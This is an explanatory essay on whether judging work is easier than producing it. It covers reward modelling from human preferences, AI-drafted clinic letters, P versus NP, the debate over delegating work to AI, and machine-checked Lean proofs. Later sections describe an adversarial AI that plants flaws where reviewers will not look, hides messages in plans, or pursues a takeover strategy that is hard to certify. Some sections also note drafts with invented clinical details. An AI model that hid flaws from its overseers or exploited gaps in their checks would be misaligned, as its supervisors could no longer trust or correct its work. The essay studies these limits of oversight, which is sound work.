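# Is judging work easier than producing it? Expert judgement, tacit knowledge and the supervision of AI

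## What does it mean to say that judging work is easier than producing it?

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. People mark which of a system's outputs are better, and the developers adjust the system to produce more like those. This approach is useful where people can recognise good work more easily than they can make it themselves or write down beforehand what it must contain. AI researchers usually express this idea as "evaluation is easier than generation". Generation means producing an output, such as a proof, a program, a diagnosis or a story, and evaluation means judging how good an output is.

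Suppose an experienced physician receives messages from patients through a hospital's messaging system. An AI system drafts a letter in reply to each message, and she sends the draft, edits it or throws it away. Several large American health systems have introduced such tools, and *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of them. The physician knows a good letter when she reads one. No physician needs a rule to spot the tactless descriptions of patients' body weight reported in *Large language models and artificial intelligence* (Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven studies of AI-written clinic letters. But if the hospital asked her for the rule that separates good letters from bad ones, she could offer only maxims (be kind, be clear, don't alarm people), and plenty of bad letters obey all of them. Knowledge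 that a person shows in what they recognise but cannot fully state is called tacit knowledge.

She can't catch every error just by reading, though. In simulated orthopaedic cases that Sheldon and colleagues describe, the AI added details that nobody had given it, such as a specific date for removing a cast. A sentence like that reads well, so she has to check the patient's record to catch the error.

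### The two assumptions and the training loop

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the idea explicitly. It proposes a way to get AI systems to do what their users intend, based on two assumptions.

The first assumption is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They reason that most people manage to work out what others want, and that machine learning, given enough labelled examples, can already handle concepts nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture one of a cat. The second is that, for many tasks worth solving, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

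Together the assumptions support a training loop called reward modelling. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already built a version of it, with three processes running side by side:

1. The AI system acts, and a person looks at pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict which behaviour the person would prefer.
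3. The AI system trains by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to get high scores from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies new clips.

The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, more than a person could watch. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, in which a person only had to recognise the better attempt. It is hard to see how anyone would write a formula that rewards a good backflip, or demonstrate a backflip by steering the robot's joints.

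In this way, people can train a system to do what they cannot do themselves. Leike and colleagues describe it as separating *what* the system should achieve from *how* to achieve it. A teacher who demonstrates a task has to know how to do it, and the pupil will rarely end up far better than the teacher. If the teacher only judges results, the training algorithm can work out which of many small movements led to the good landing. The physician can already write letters well, but the loop saves her labour and lets her pass on standards that she could not put in a rulebook.

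The two assumptions can fail separately. Suppose the physician judges well, but the reward model gives higher scores to longer letters because the ones she liked happened to be long. Training then produces longer letters. Or suppose the reward model copies her judgement perfectly, but she keeps missing the invented dates. Training then does nothing to discourage the system from inventing them.

### Easier in what sense?

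Leike and colleagues leave "easier" fairly open. They say it could mean that a task takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or that it is less difficult by something like the formal measures computer scientists use. Judging work can be easier than producing it by one of these measures but not by another.

The hospital studies suggest that working from an AI draft can be less tiring than writing a reply without being any faster. In a pilot included in Hu and colleagues' review, Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave AI drafts to 162 clinicians. The clinicians spent as long as before reading messages and writing replies, but their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly. In another of the reviewed studies, by Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Editing a draft involves both judging and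 producing, so neither study shows how much time or effort judging takes on its own.

Judging can also be easier in the sense that it takes less skill. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay about the approach to alignment at the AI company OpenAI, Jan Leike points out that almost anyone in the crowd at a sports match can tell which team is ahead, but almost no one there could play at that level. Shoppers compare smartphones that they could never build. In these cases the judge doesn't need the years of training that producing the work requires, whether or not judging takes less time.

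In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as a standard example from computation. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidate numbers against the constraints, while checking a filled-in grid is trivial. Wei also lists tasks where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for instance, takes about as much work as adding them. Other things are much harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Leike gives a similar exception in his essay, noting that signatures are easier to write than to authenticate.

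Leike and colleagues concede that tasks with very few possible outputs are another class of exceptions. If the question is whether a tumour is malignant and the answer is just "yes", judging the answer means answering the question again. They think judging becomes easier than producing once the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to assess than to come up with.

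Even where judging is easier than producing, it may not be easy. One hypothetical task in the 2018 paper is training an AI to write fantasy novels. Reading a novel takes far less time than writing one, but a person who must read a whole novel for every judgement will not make many judgements. Leike's essay gives the example of nutritional supplements. Buyers lack the laboratory equipment needed to tell a good product from a bad one, so the market is often full of poor products. Judging also takes time for every output, including the useless ones. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York who used only 19.4% of the drafts an AI system wrote for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, even though 80% of messages never got a reply, and the surplus drafts added to the reading. So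 for training, whether judging is easier than producing matters less than whether the available judge can judge well enough with the time and tools they have.

### Four acts of judging

A good deal of confusion comes from using "judging" for acts that differ greatly in difficulty. There are at least four of them.

Judging can mean choosing the better of two outputs, as when the physician reads two drafts and says which she prefers. Christiano and colleagues chose this format because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. But a comparison doesn't show whether either draft is fit to send, since both may contain the same invented date.

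One kind of judging is confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out. If a nurse tells the physician that the record has no date for removing the cast, the physician can check by looking in one place. Similarly, Leike said in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that when a language model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been. Much of the research on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on work that unaided people cannot judge reliably, builds on this difference.

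When the physician has to find a flaw unaided, nobody tells her where to look, and she must decide which of the letter's statements to check against the record. Leike takes the amount of buggy code in the world as evidence that people are not very good at finding flaws unaided.

To *certify that there is no flaw*, she has to check every statement in the letter and also think of whatever it ought to mention and doesn't. One confirmed flaw is enough to reject a letter, but a letter that passes a hundred checks could still fail another. Missing a flaw can be dangerous. Chen and colleagues (2024), also included in Hu and colleagues' review, had oncologists assess AI replies to 100 hypothetical patient messages, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

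A layperson can notice that the photos on a site like Instagram don't load, but can't certify that the site keeps passwords safe. Wei writes that such a site takes a team of engineers years to build, yet any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. That applies to noticing visible faults but not to certifying that there are no hidden ones. The gap between the two widens if whoever produced the work wants to hide something. Leike notes that someone who controls only the randomness used in training a model can plant a hidden weakness in it, and that a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it. Leike adds that if the reviewer isn't allowed to run suspicious code to see what it does, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

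Evidence that people are good at one of these acts is therefore only weak evidence that they are good at the others. In Christiano and colleagues' loop, people only choose between two clips. A hospital that wanted to send AI letters without any physician reading them would need something much closer to certification.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The difficulty of judging also depends on the kind of task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, terms taken from a November 2024 post on Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

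A *crisp* task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although they would struggle to specify the criteria they use. In a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, human judgement is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues place much of scientific research in this category. They note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon it.

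Definitions of a "fuzzy" task vary. The blog series *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether the goal was met. By that definition, the bus photograph is not fuzzy at all. Bowkis and colleagues' definition has the advantage of separating tasks whose criteria nobody can state from tasks that people judge badly.

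A letter to a patient raises both crisp questions, such as whether the cast date matches the record, which is tedious to check, and fuzzy ones, such as what else the letter should contain. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. By their measure, this would spare the second clinician only 24% of the editing, about the same as the best AI drafts (26%). The replies differ partly because clinicians disagree about what to include. Some think that telling patients what to do if things get worse burdens them more than it helps.

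That measure probably overstates how much clinicians disagree as judges, because it compares what they write, and a physician may approve a letter she would never have written herself. Ratings are more direct evidence. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) had clinicians rate AI replies to 51 messages, and gives variation in those ratings as one reason why a human should still review every reply. Averaging the ratings of enough judges removes some of this disagreement but not an error they all share, which is why the hard-to-supervise category needs its own name.

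### Verifier's law

If training runs on judgement, one would expect AI to improve fastest where judging is easiest. Wei calls this "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
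- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions, where a bare pass or fail would say less.

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, worked on problems of this type. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to check, and thorough tests make a program much quicker to check.

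Wei uses "proportional" figuratively and measures neither quantity. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because tasks that are hard to grade seldom become benchmarks, as Wei partly acknowledges and *Benchmarking Real Work* argues at more length. A record made up almost entirely of easy-to-check tasks cannot show that AI did worse on hard-to-check ones. The little evidence available on hard-to-check tasks does support Wei. *Benchmarking Real Work* notes anecdotally that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, came to write almost all of the company's research code, while fuzzy tasks such as research taste might turn out to be the bottleneck.

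The physician's letters do badly on Wei's list. Physicians disagree about what makes a good letter, checking one against the record takes more than a few seconds, and a physician reads one letter at a time. A reward model fixes part of this because it can score a letter almost instantly, score thousands in parallel and rank them. It may also smooth out some of the differences between physicians. But if all the physicians who trained it overlook invented dates, it will also give high scores to letters that contain them.

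## When is checking an answer provably easier than finding one?

Wei's sudoku example has an exact counterpart in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems take to solve. "Easier" there means taking fewer computing steps, regardless of anyone's skill or fatigue. The most important measure is how fast that number grows as problems get bigger.

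### A formula small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a clinic has three physicians, A, B and C, and needs a rota for one night. Each of them either works or doesn't, and the rota has to make this formula true:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) and (A or C)

In words, A or B works; if A works, so does C; B and C never work together; and A or C works. Computer scientists call the task of deciding whether any values make such a formula true the *satisfiability problem*. Three yes/no variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rotas, few enough to list:

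| A | B | C | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | not B or not C |
| yes | yes | no | not A or C |
| yes | no | yes | none |
| yes | no | no | not A or C |
| no | yes | yes | not B or not C |
| no | yes | no | A or C |
| no | no | yes | A or B |
| no | no | no | A or B; A or C |

The only rota that works has A and C on duty and B at home. Anyone who has it can convince a colleague that the formula is satisfiable by going through the four conditions once. The answer is "yes, a rota exists", and the rota is its *certificate*, meaning extra evidence supplied with an answer to make checking quick.

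With 50 physicians, checking a proposed rota still takes one pass through the formula. A blind search may have to try all 2^50 rotas, or about 10^15. A computer trying a million a second would need up to 36 years, and with ten more physicians it could need more than 36,000 years. Real solvers use better methods than blind search and routinely handle formulas with thousands of variables, but no known method is fast on every formula.

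Complexity theorists count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. *P* is the class of yes/no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that the answer for an input x is "yes" exactly when V accepts x together with some certificate w, whose length is at most a fixed power of the length of x. The definition doesn't require a quick way of finding w, or certificates for "no" answers.

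Every problem in P is in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, which was still open as of December 2026. Satisfiability is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Such a method could also be used to find solutions, not just detect whether they exist. It could set each physician's assignment in turn, testing each time whether the formula can still be satisfied, and complete a rota for 50 physicians in about 50 tests.

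Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they are right, some problems have answers that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so the best-known formal version of "checking is easier than finding" remains a conjecture.

### The gap is the cost of search

Anyone with a reliable way to check answers can also produce one, though slowly, by checking each candidate in turn and stopping at the first that passes. The table above shows this procedure. In problems like these, the difference between producing an answer and checking one is therefore the work of searching.

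Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that checking can be easier than finding in software analysis. They compare finding true statements about what a program does, without running it, with checking statements that somebody else proposes. When the set of possible statements is finite, the two problems are equivalent, meaning that a program that solves one can be turned into a program that solves the other. When the set is infinite, finding is strictly harder. Their result concerns what can be computed at all, not how long it takes, so finding a statement could still take far longer than checking one even when the problems are equivalent.

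In one simple case, we can prove how long a search must take. Suppose the checker is a sealed box that accepts or rejects a rota without giving reasons, and exactly one of the 2^50 possible rotas is right. Each failed guess rules out only that rota, so even the best search method on an ordinary computer needs about 5.6 × 10^14 guesses on average.

A solver can read the formula as well as test answers against it, though, and this is why P versus NP is hard. A person who reads the clinic's conditions can skip most of the table. If A stays at home, B and C must both work, but they never work together. So A must work, which means C works and therefore B doesn't. Reaching this answer took a few deductions, without testing any rotas. To prove that P and NP differ, somebody would have to show that no shortcut is fast on every formula.

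### Problems where producing is easier

The AI researcher John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), objected that people who take their intuition from P versus NP have picked a special set of problems, because NP is by definition the class where checking is easy. The theory supports only the narrower claim that, in Wentworth's words, "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

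His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do, but no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. The standard argument starts by supposing that some program H could. We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when it runs on its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H's answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "doesn't halt". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer about D. That answer is wrong, so H can't exist.

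Commenters on the post added less exotic examples of things that are easy to make but hard to check. A semiprime is the product of two primes, so anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes. But to tell whether a given number is a semiprime, one would have to factor it, and no publicly known method can factor numbers of around 600 digits in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. Another example uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any input into a string that is very hard to trace back. Anyone can hash a large prime, but it is very hard to recognise that a string is the hash of some prime without knowing which one.

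Factoring is also a standard example of checking being easier than finding. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2024) points out that two proposed prime factors are quick to check but can be practically impossible to find. Both uses of the example are right because the tasks differ. If the task is to factor a number that somebody else chose, producing the answer is hard and checking it is easy. If the task is to supply any semiprime, the producer can choose two primes, multiply them and hand over only the product, which is easy to produce but hard to check. One commenter complained that Wentworth's example switches from finding a solution to a given problem to finding a problem that has a given solution.

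In the semiprime and hash examples, the producer has a certificate but withholds it. Anyone given the two primes can confirm that a number is a semiprime by multiplying them and running a fast primality test on each. Checking the hash only requires recomputing it from the original prime. A program that halts also has a certificate, the record of its whole run, but no program can compute in advance how long such a record might have to be.

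Another commenter put this in general terms. For any yes/no problem and any valid proof system, checking is trivially no harder than finding a proof, because the checker can ignore the proof and use the finder's method. The substantial claim, which is not circular, is that for some problems checking is feasible while finding a proof is infeasible in every proof system. Wentworth's point holds only as a claim about scope, that P versus NP has no bearing on how much of the work people care about comes with certificates. The physician who gets an AI-drafted letter usually gets no certificate with it. She sees the date for removing the cast but no pointer to the line in the record, if there is one, that it came from.

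Rice's theorem extends the halting result to any question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them. No program can answer such a question correctly for every program it might receive. Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody can show a superintelligent AI system to be safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, rejects the inference. By similar reasoning all programs would be unpredictable, yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works on arbitrary programs, but engineers can still write particular programs whose behaviour they can establish, and they have done so for software as complicated as an operating system.

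That seems right to me, but it only helps when somebody builds the system so that people can reason about it.

 Rice's theorem still applies to a checker that has to accept whatever program anyone sends it.

### What a person who delegates can refuse

Whether checking an answer is easier than finding one matters a lot for the supervision of AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 backflip work, thinks checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth argued that, if so, delegation is viable in some deep sense.

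Impossibility results are about the hardest inputs, and a buyer can refuse those. Commenters who defended delegation under Wentworth's 2022 post used the example of somebody ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make, while judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". The buyer can avoid that judgement by asking for a taller pile. Likewise, somebody who orders a program that halts may receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They can send it back without working out whether it halts.

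Another commenter pointed out that people can write harmless HTML, the code behind web pages, but that it is rather hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. So most websites already bar users from posting HTML and offer a simpler format in which harm is much easier to rule out.

A buyer who refuses work that nobody can plainly check will lose whatever good work is of that kind. With halting programs the loss is close to nothing, because plenty of plainly halting programs will do the job. With a research plan it could be large, if the best plan is one whose merits only show years later. The buyer must also be able to tell what is plainly checkable. For example, a program that seems certain to run forever can contain a trick that makes it stop.

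The defenders also replied that somebody could point out the trick to the buyer, who would then see it. They conceded that finding a security hole in a large body of code is extremely hard, since an attacker can hide a single flaw while whoever protects the code has to watch all of it. But they argued that a correct report of a hole is usually quite easy to confirm, and that AI systems could do the reporting. They asked the sceptics for an example of software with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

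Nobody in the thread produced an example. One sceptic replied that the lack of examples is weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, and suggested looking at contests in deliberately obscure code. A defender had looked at some results from the Underhanded C competition, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. In software, people can also test a claim without following the argument for it. If Alice reports a vulnerability and nobody understands her reasoning, she can demonstrate it by breaking into the system.

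The sceptic's other evidence was that juries are unreliable, which might mean that ordinary people can't tell when one lawyer has correctly identified a flaw in the other's case. Another commenter noted that jurors may also get unclear instructions or ignore them. So the claim that flaws are easy to confirm looks well supported for software, where an attack can prove that a flaw is real. But the claim is empirical, and no theorem extends it to fields without such a test.

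### Certifying that nothing is wrong

Suppose the clinic's rota must also satisfy (not A or B), so that A works only if B does. The one rota that worked now fails, and the formula has no solution. One working rota is enough to show that a formula has a solution, but the obvious way to show that it has none is to check all eight possible rotas, or all 2^50 if there are 50 physicians. Shorter arguments often exist, like the deductions above, but nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has one, and most complexity theorists think some don't. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable belongs to a class of problems called *co-NP*, in which a single counterexample, here a working rota, is enough to prove that the answer is "no".

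Certifying that code has no security hole is a similar problem, because the claim covers every input that anyone could send. A commenter gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even if there is no message, seeing the plan doesn't make that easy to verify. Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world could be harder still, more like analysing a long game. Proposals for debate between AI systems aim at this sort of problem.

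The sceptics' strongest reply was that a reviewer who asks an AI system for problems, fixes them and asks again can confirm every report and still have no reason to trust the system when it says that everything is fine. An adversary makes this worse by looking for places the reviewer won't check, whereas honest mistakes aren't placed to escape notice. Sending back anything unclear is also weaker protection against an adversary who is searching for work that seems clear but isn't.

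One sceptic argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, the sceptic said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. A defender replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud.

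The strength of that retort depends on how much harm one failure could do. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of catching each planted flaw, independently of the others. Someone who plants one flaw in each of 20 pieces of work has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, which would deter most contractors. But each flaw still has a 90% chance of getting through. Occasional detection may be enough for ordinary work, where mistakes are recoverable and cheats have something to lose. It isn't enough where a single hidden flaw could do irreversible damage, so the sceptics' point still holds for that kind of work.

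### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases in a finite number of steps, each of which can be checked. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, a^n + b^n never equals c^n for any positive whole numbers a, b and c and any exponent n above 2. Nobody could test every combination, but a proof covers them all. Checking a proof is also provably easier than finding one. In any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, but a fairly simple program can check any proof written out in full.

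Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in full, and a core program called the kernel checks each step. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

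The formalization exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a different route around the problem. So the group theorists who accepted the classification were right about the result, although parts of the written argument for it were wrong or incomplete. An expert reader can pass over a gap because the conclusion is plausible, but Lean's kernel rejects a proof with a gap even if the conclusion is plausible.

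Checking on this scale takes little insight but a lot of hardware. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and compiling the code took a borrowed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). The checker can also be faulty. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a proof of something false.

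More fundamentally, a proof checker can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Lean's reference manual says the check is meaningful only if one believes that the formal statement matches its informal meaning. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It quantifies over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but would reject any proof of it, so this particular mistake would come to light as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement.

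Misstatements that happen to be true are more dangerous, because they can be proved. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, lists several kinds. A statement can be vacuous because nothing satisfies its condition. For example, one could prove anything about even primes greater than 2. A statement can also have extra restrictions, so that the proof establishes less than the mathematician claims.

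Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main one. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check doesn't cover the conjecture.

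A Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with the informal one easily, but not when the statement rests on thousands of lines of definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library just to state the problem. Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully, and writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is decent evidence that no wrong definition leaves a real simple group off the list, because if one did, the theorem would be false and have no proof. If a definition were so loose that it let in extra groups, however, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and the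 kernel would still accept the proof.

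## How well do people judge work they did not produce?

Very little work comes with a proof that a computer can check, so how well people judge the rest is an empirical question. Leike thinks people generally judge work better than they could produce it. Most of the evidence in his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* comes from ordinary life, including the examples of the sports crowd and smartphones.

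### Sport, phones and jobs

Leike argues that a sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can tell who is ahead and which moves are impressive. It also has to be hard to play well, or the best players wouldn't stand out. To see who is ahead, football supporters look at the scoreboard and chess spectators count the pieces, although Leike admits that evaluating a chess position well can be difficult.

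Sport is weak evidence about how well people judge other work. Popular sports are easy to judge partly because people don't watch games they can't follow, but medicine and software weren't chosen for being easy to judge.

Employee assessment is a better test. A company has to assess employees in much less time than they spend working. If those short assessments were worthless, Leike argues, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and companies that skipped the assessments would outcompete the rest. This shows at most that assessments are worth what companies spend on them, and Leike doesn't claim that they are perfectly accurate. Managers also have months to see how someone's work turns out, unlike a person reviewing a single document.

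Phone buyers can compare even vague qualities, such as how nice a phone is to hold, but they also read reviews by people who have tested it for longer. Buyers of food supplements, one of the exceptions Leike allows, have no such help and can only take the pills and see how they feel. Signatures, another exception, are hard to judge because forgers imitate genuine ones.

### The air-conditioner dispute

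In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth thinks most goods are more like supplements than phones, in that buyers often miss their flaws. Wentworth guesses that a close look at almost any household object would reveal flaws that make life worse and would be worth paying to fix. For example, people get a sore neck from a badly placed screen and don't connect the two, because they adjusted to the awkward angle without noticing. If buyers don't notice a flaw, the manufacturer has little reason to fix it.

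Wentworth's main example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It cools the room by blowing hot air out of the window, and warm outdoor air leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose would largely avoid this by supplying the machine with outdoor air. Wentworth found no customer review that mentioned the problem, even among the one-star reviews.

In a home test, Wentworth compared an air conditioner with one hose and with two. On the high fan setting, one hose made the room 5.2°F cooler than no air conditioning, and two hoses made it 9.1°F cooler. On the low setting, the figures were 7.5°F and 9.6°F. Wentworth concludes in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that two hoses work about twice as well, with large error bars. That implies a loss of about 50% from using one hose. Christiano estimated the loss at 25–30%, and later at 35–40% after allowing for humidity.

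It's less clear that buyers made a mistake. Commenters pointed out that a single-hose machine is cheaper and simpler, and that it did cool the room to a comfortable temperature. One checked a large Dutch retailer, in a country with few hot days, and found that only 3 of its 694 models had two hoses. Wentworth replied that a hose costs about $20 and that buyers would pay for it if they understood the benefit. We can't tell from sales figures who is right, because buyers who don't notice a flaw buy the same machine as buyers who don't mind it.

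Christiano never replied to the 2024 post, but a commenter who shares his general view objected that Wentworth was attacking a different claim. The commenter argued that unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator show that judging refrigerators is imperfect. They would show that judging is no easier than producing only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws. Another commenter said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one.

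This reply is evidence against the claim that judging is as hard as producing, but it gives less support to the claim that delegation is safe. Wentworth answered that a buyer can easily get somebody else to make a chair with the properties the buyer can check, but those rarely include all the properties that matter. The same problem arises if training rewards an AI system only for what its judges notice, even if doing the work would have been much harder for them than judging it.

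In the argument about hoses, Christiano overlooked a consideration that roughly halves the estimated loss, but accepted it after a commenter explained it. Christiano expects to miss many such considerations when thinking about AI, even after hundreds of hours, and relates this to the view that checking is easier than producing. Such considerations are hard to think of but easy to appreciate once somebody else has thought of them.

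### Recognising an expert

Wentworth argues more generally in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that recognising expertise takes some expertise. The essay quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who wrote that people who aren't hackers can't tell who the good hackers are. Graham also argues that a company run by people with bad taste can't fix its products by hiring a great designer, because its managers wouldn't recognise one. Portfolios wouldn't help them, and Graham thinks prizes mostly reflect fashion and networking.

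Clients in this position may not realise they have hired badly, so they can't improve by trial and error either. Wentworth is concerned with AI safety research, but the argument would apply to any work the client doesn't understand.

A critical reviewer in the comments replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, because otherwise marketplaces of ideas wouldn't work at all and nobody who solved a hard problem could convince anyone else. Christiano similarly argues that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise important new concepts they couldn't have come up with, but adds that judging a machine learning result usually takes more data than the paper contains, such as an independent replication or access to the code.

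Wentworth responds that the difficulty often lies in knowing what to ask. A layperson can see that a program runs but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand or modify it. Wentworth also says that partial knowledge usually helps, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Both accept that someone can judge work they couldn't have produced, but they disagree about how much a judge needs to know, and household examples can't settle that.

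### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review is the only one of Leike's examples that comes with measurements. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave 10% of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees, they made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of those papers. Leike calls this incredibly high agreement.

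But two committees that decided at random would also agree most of the time, because both reject most papers. If each accepts a share *a* of the papers, they both accept *a*² of them and both reject (1 − *a*)², so they agree on *a*² + (1 − *a*)². *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) gives an acceptance rate of 22.7%, which makes chance agreement 0.227² + 0.773², or about 65%. The committees' actual agreement was therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

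The other rates in this table follow from the published figures:

| | Observed | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees make the same accept/reject decision | 77% | 65% |
| The second accepts a paper that the first accepted | about 50% | 23% |
| The second rejects a paper that the first rejected | 85% | 77% |
| Both agree whether a paper deserves a talk or "spotlight" | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Leike also cites 94% agreement on which papers to choose for talks and spotlights, the conference's two honours for the best work. This is apparently the figure in the last row. Each committee chose so few papers that random choices would have produced almost as much agreement, and only three papers received an honour from both committees.

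Leike adds that the committees agreed much more often than the people who label outputs for OpenAI, who agree about 70–80% of the time. But 77% falls within that range, and the 94% is barely above chance. If the labellers were choosing between two outputs, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement. By that measure, they would have agreed more than the NeurIPS committees.

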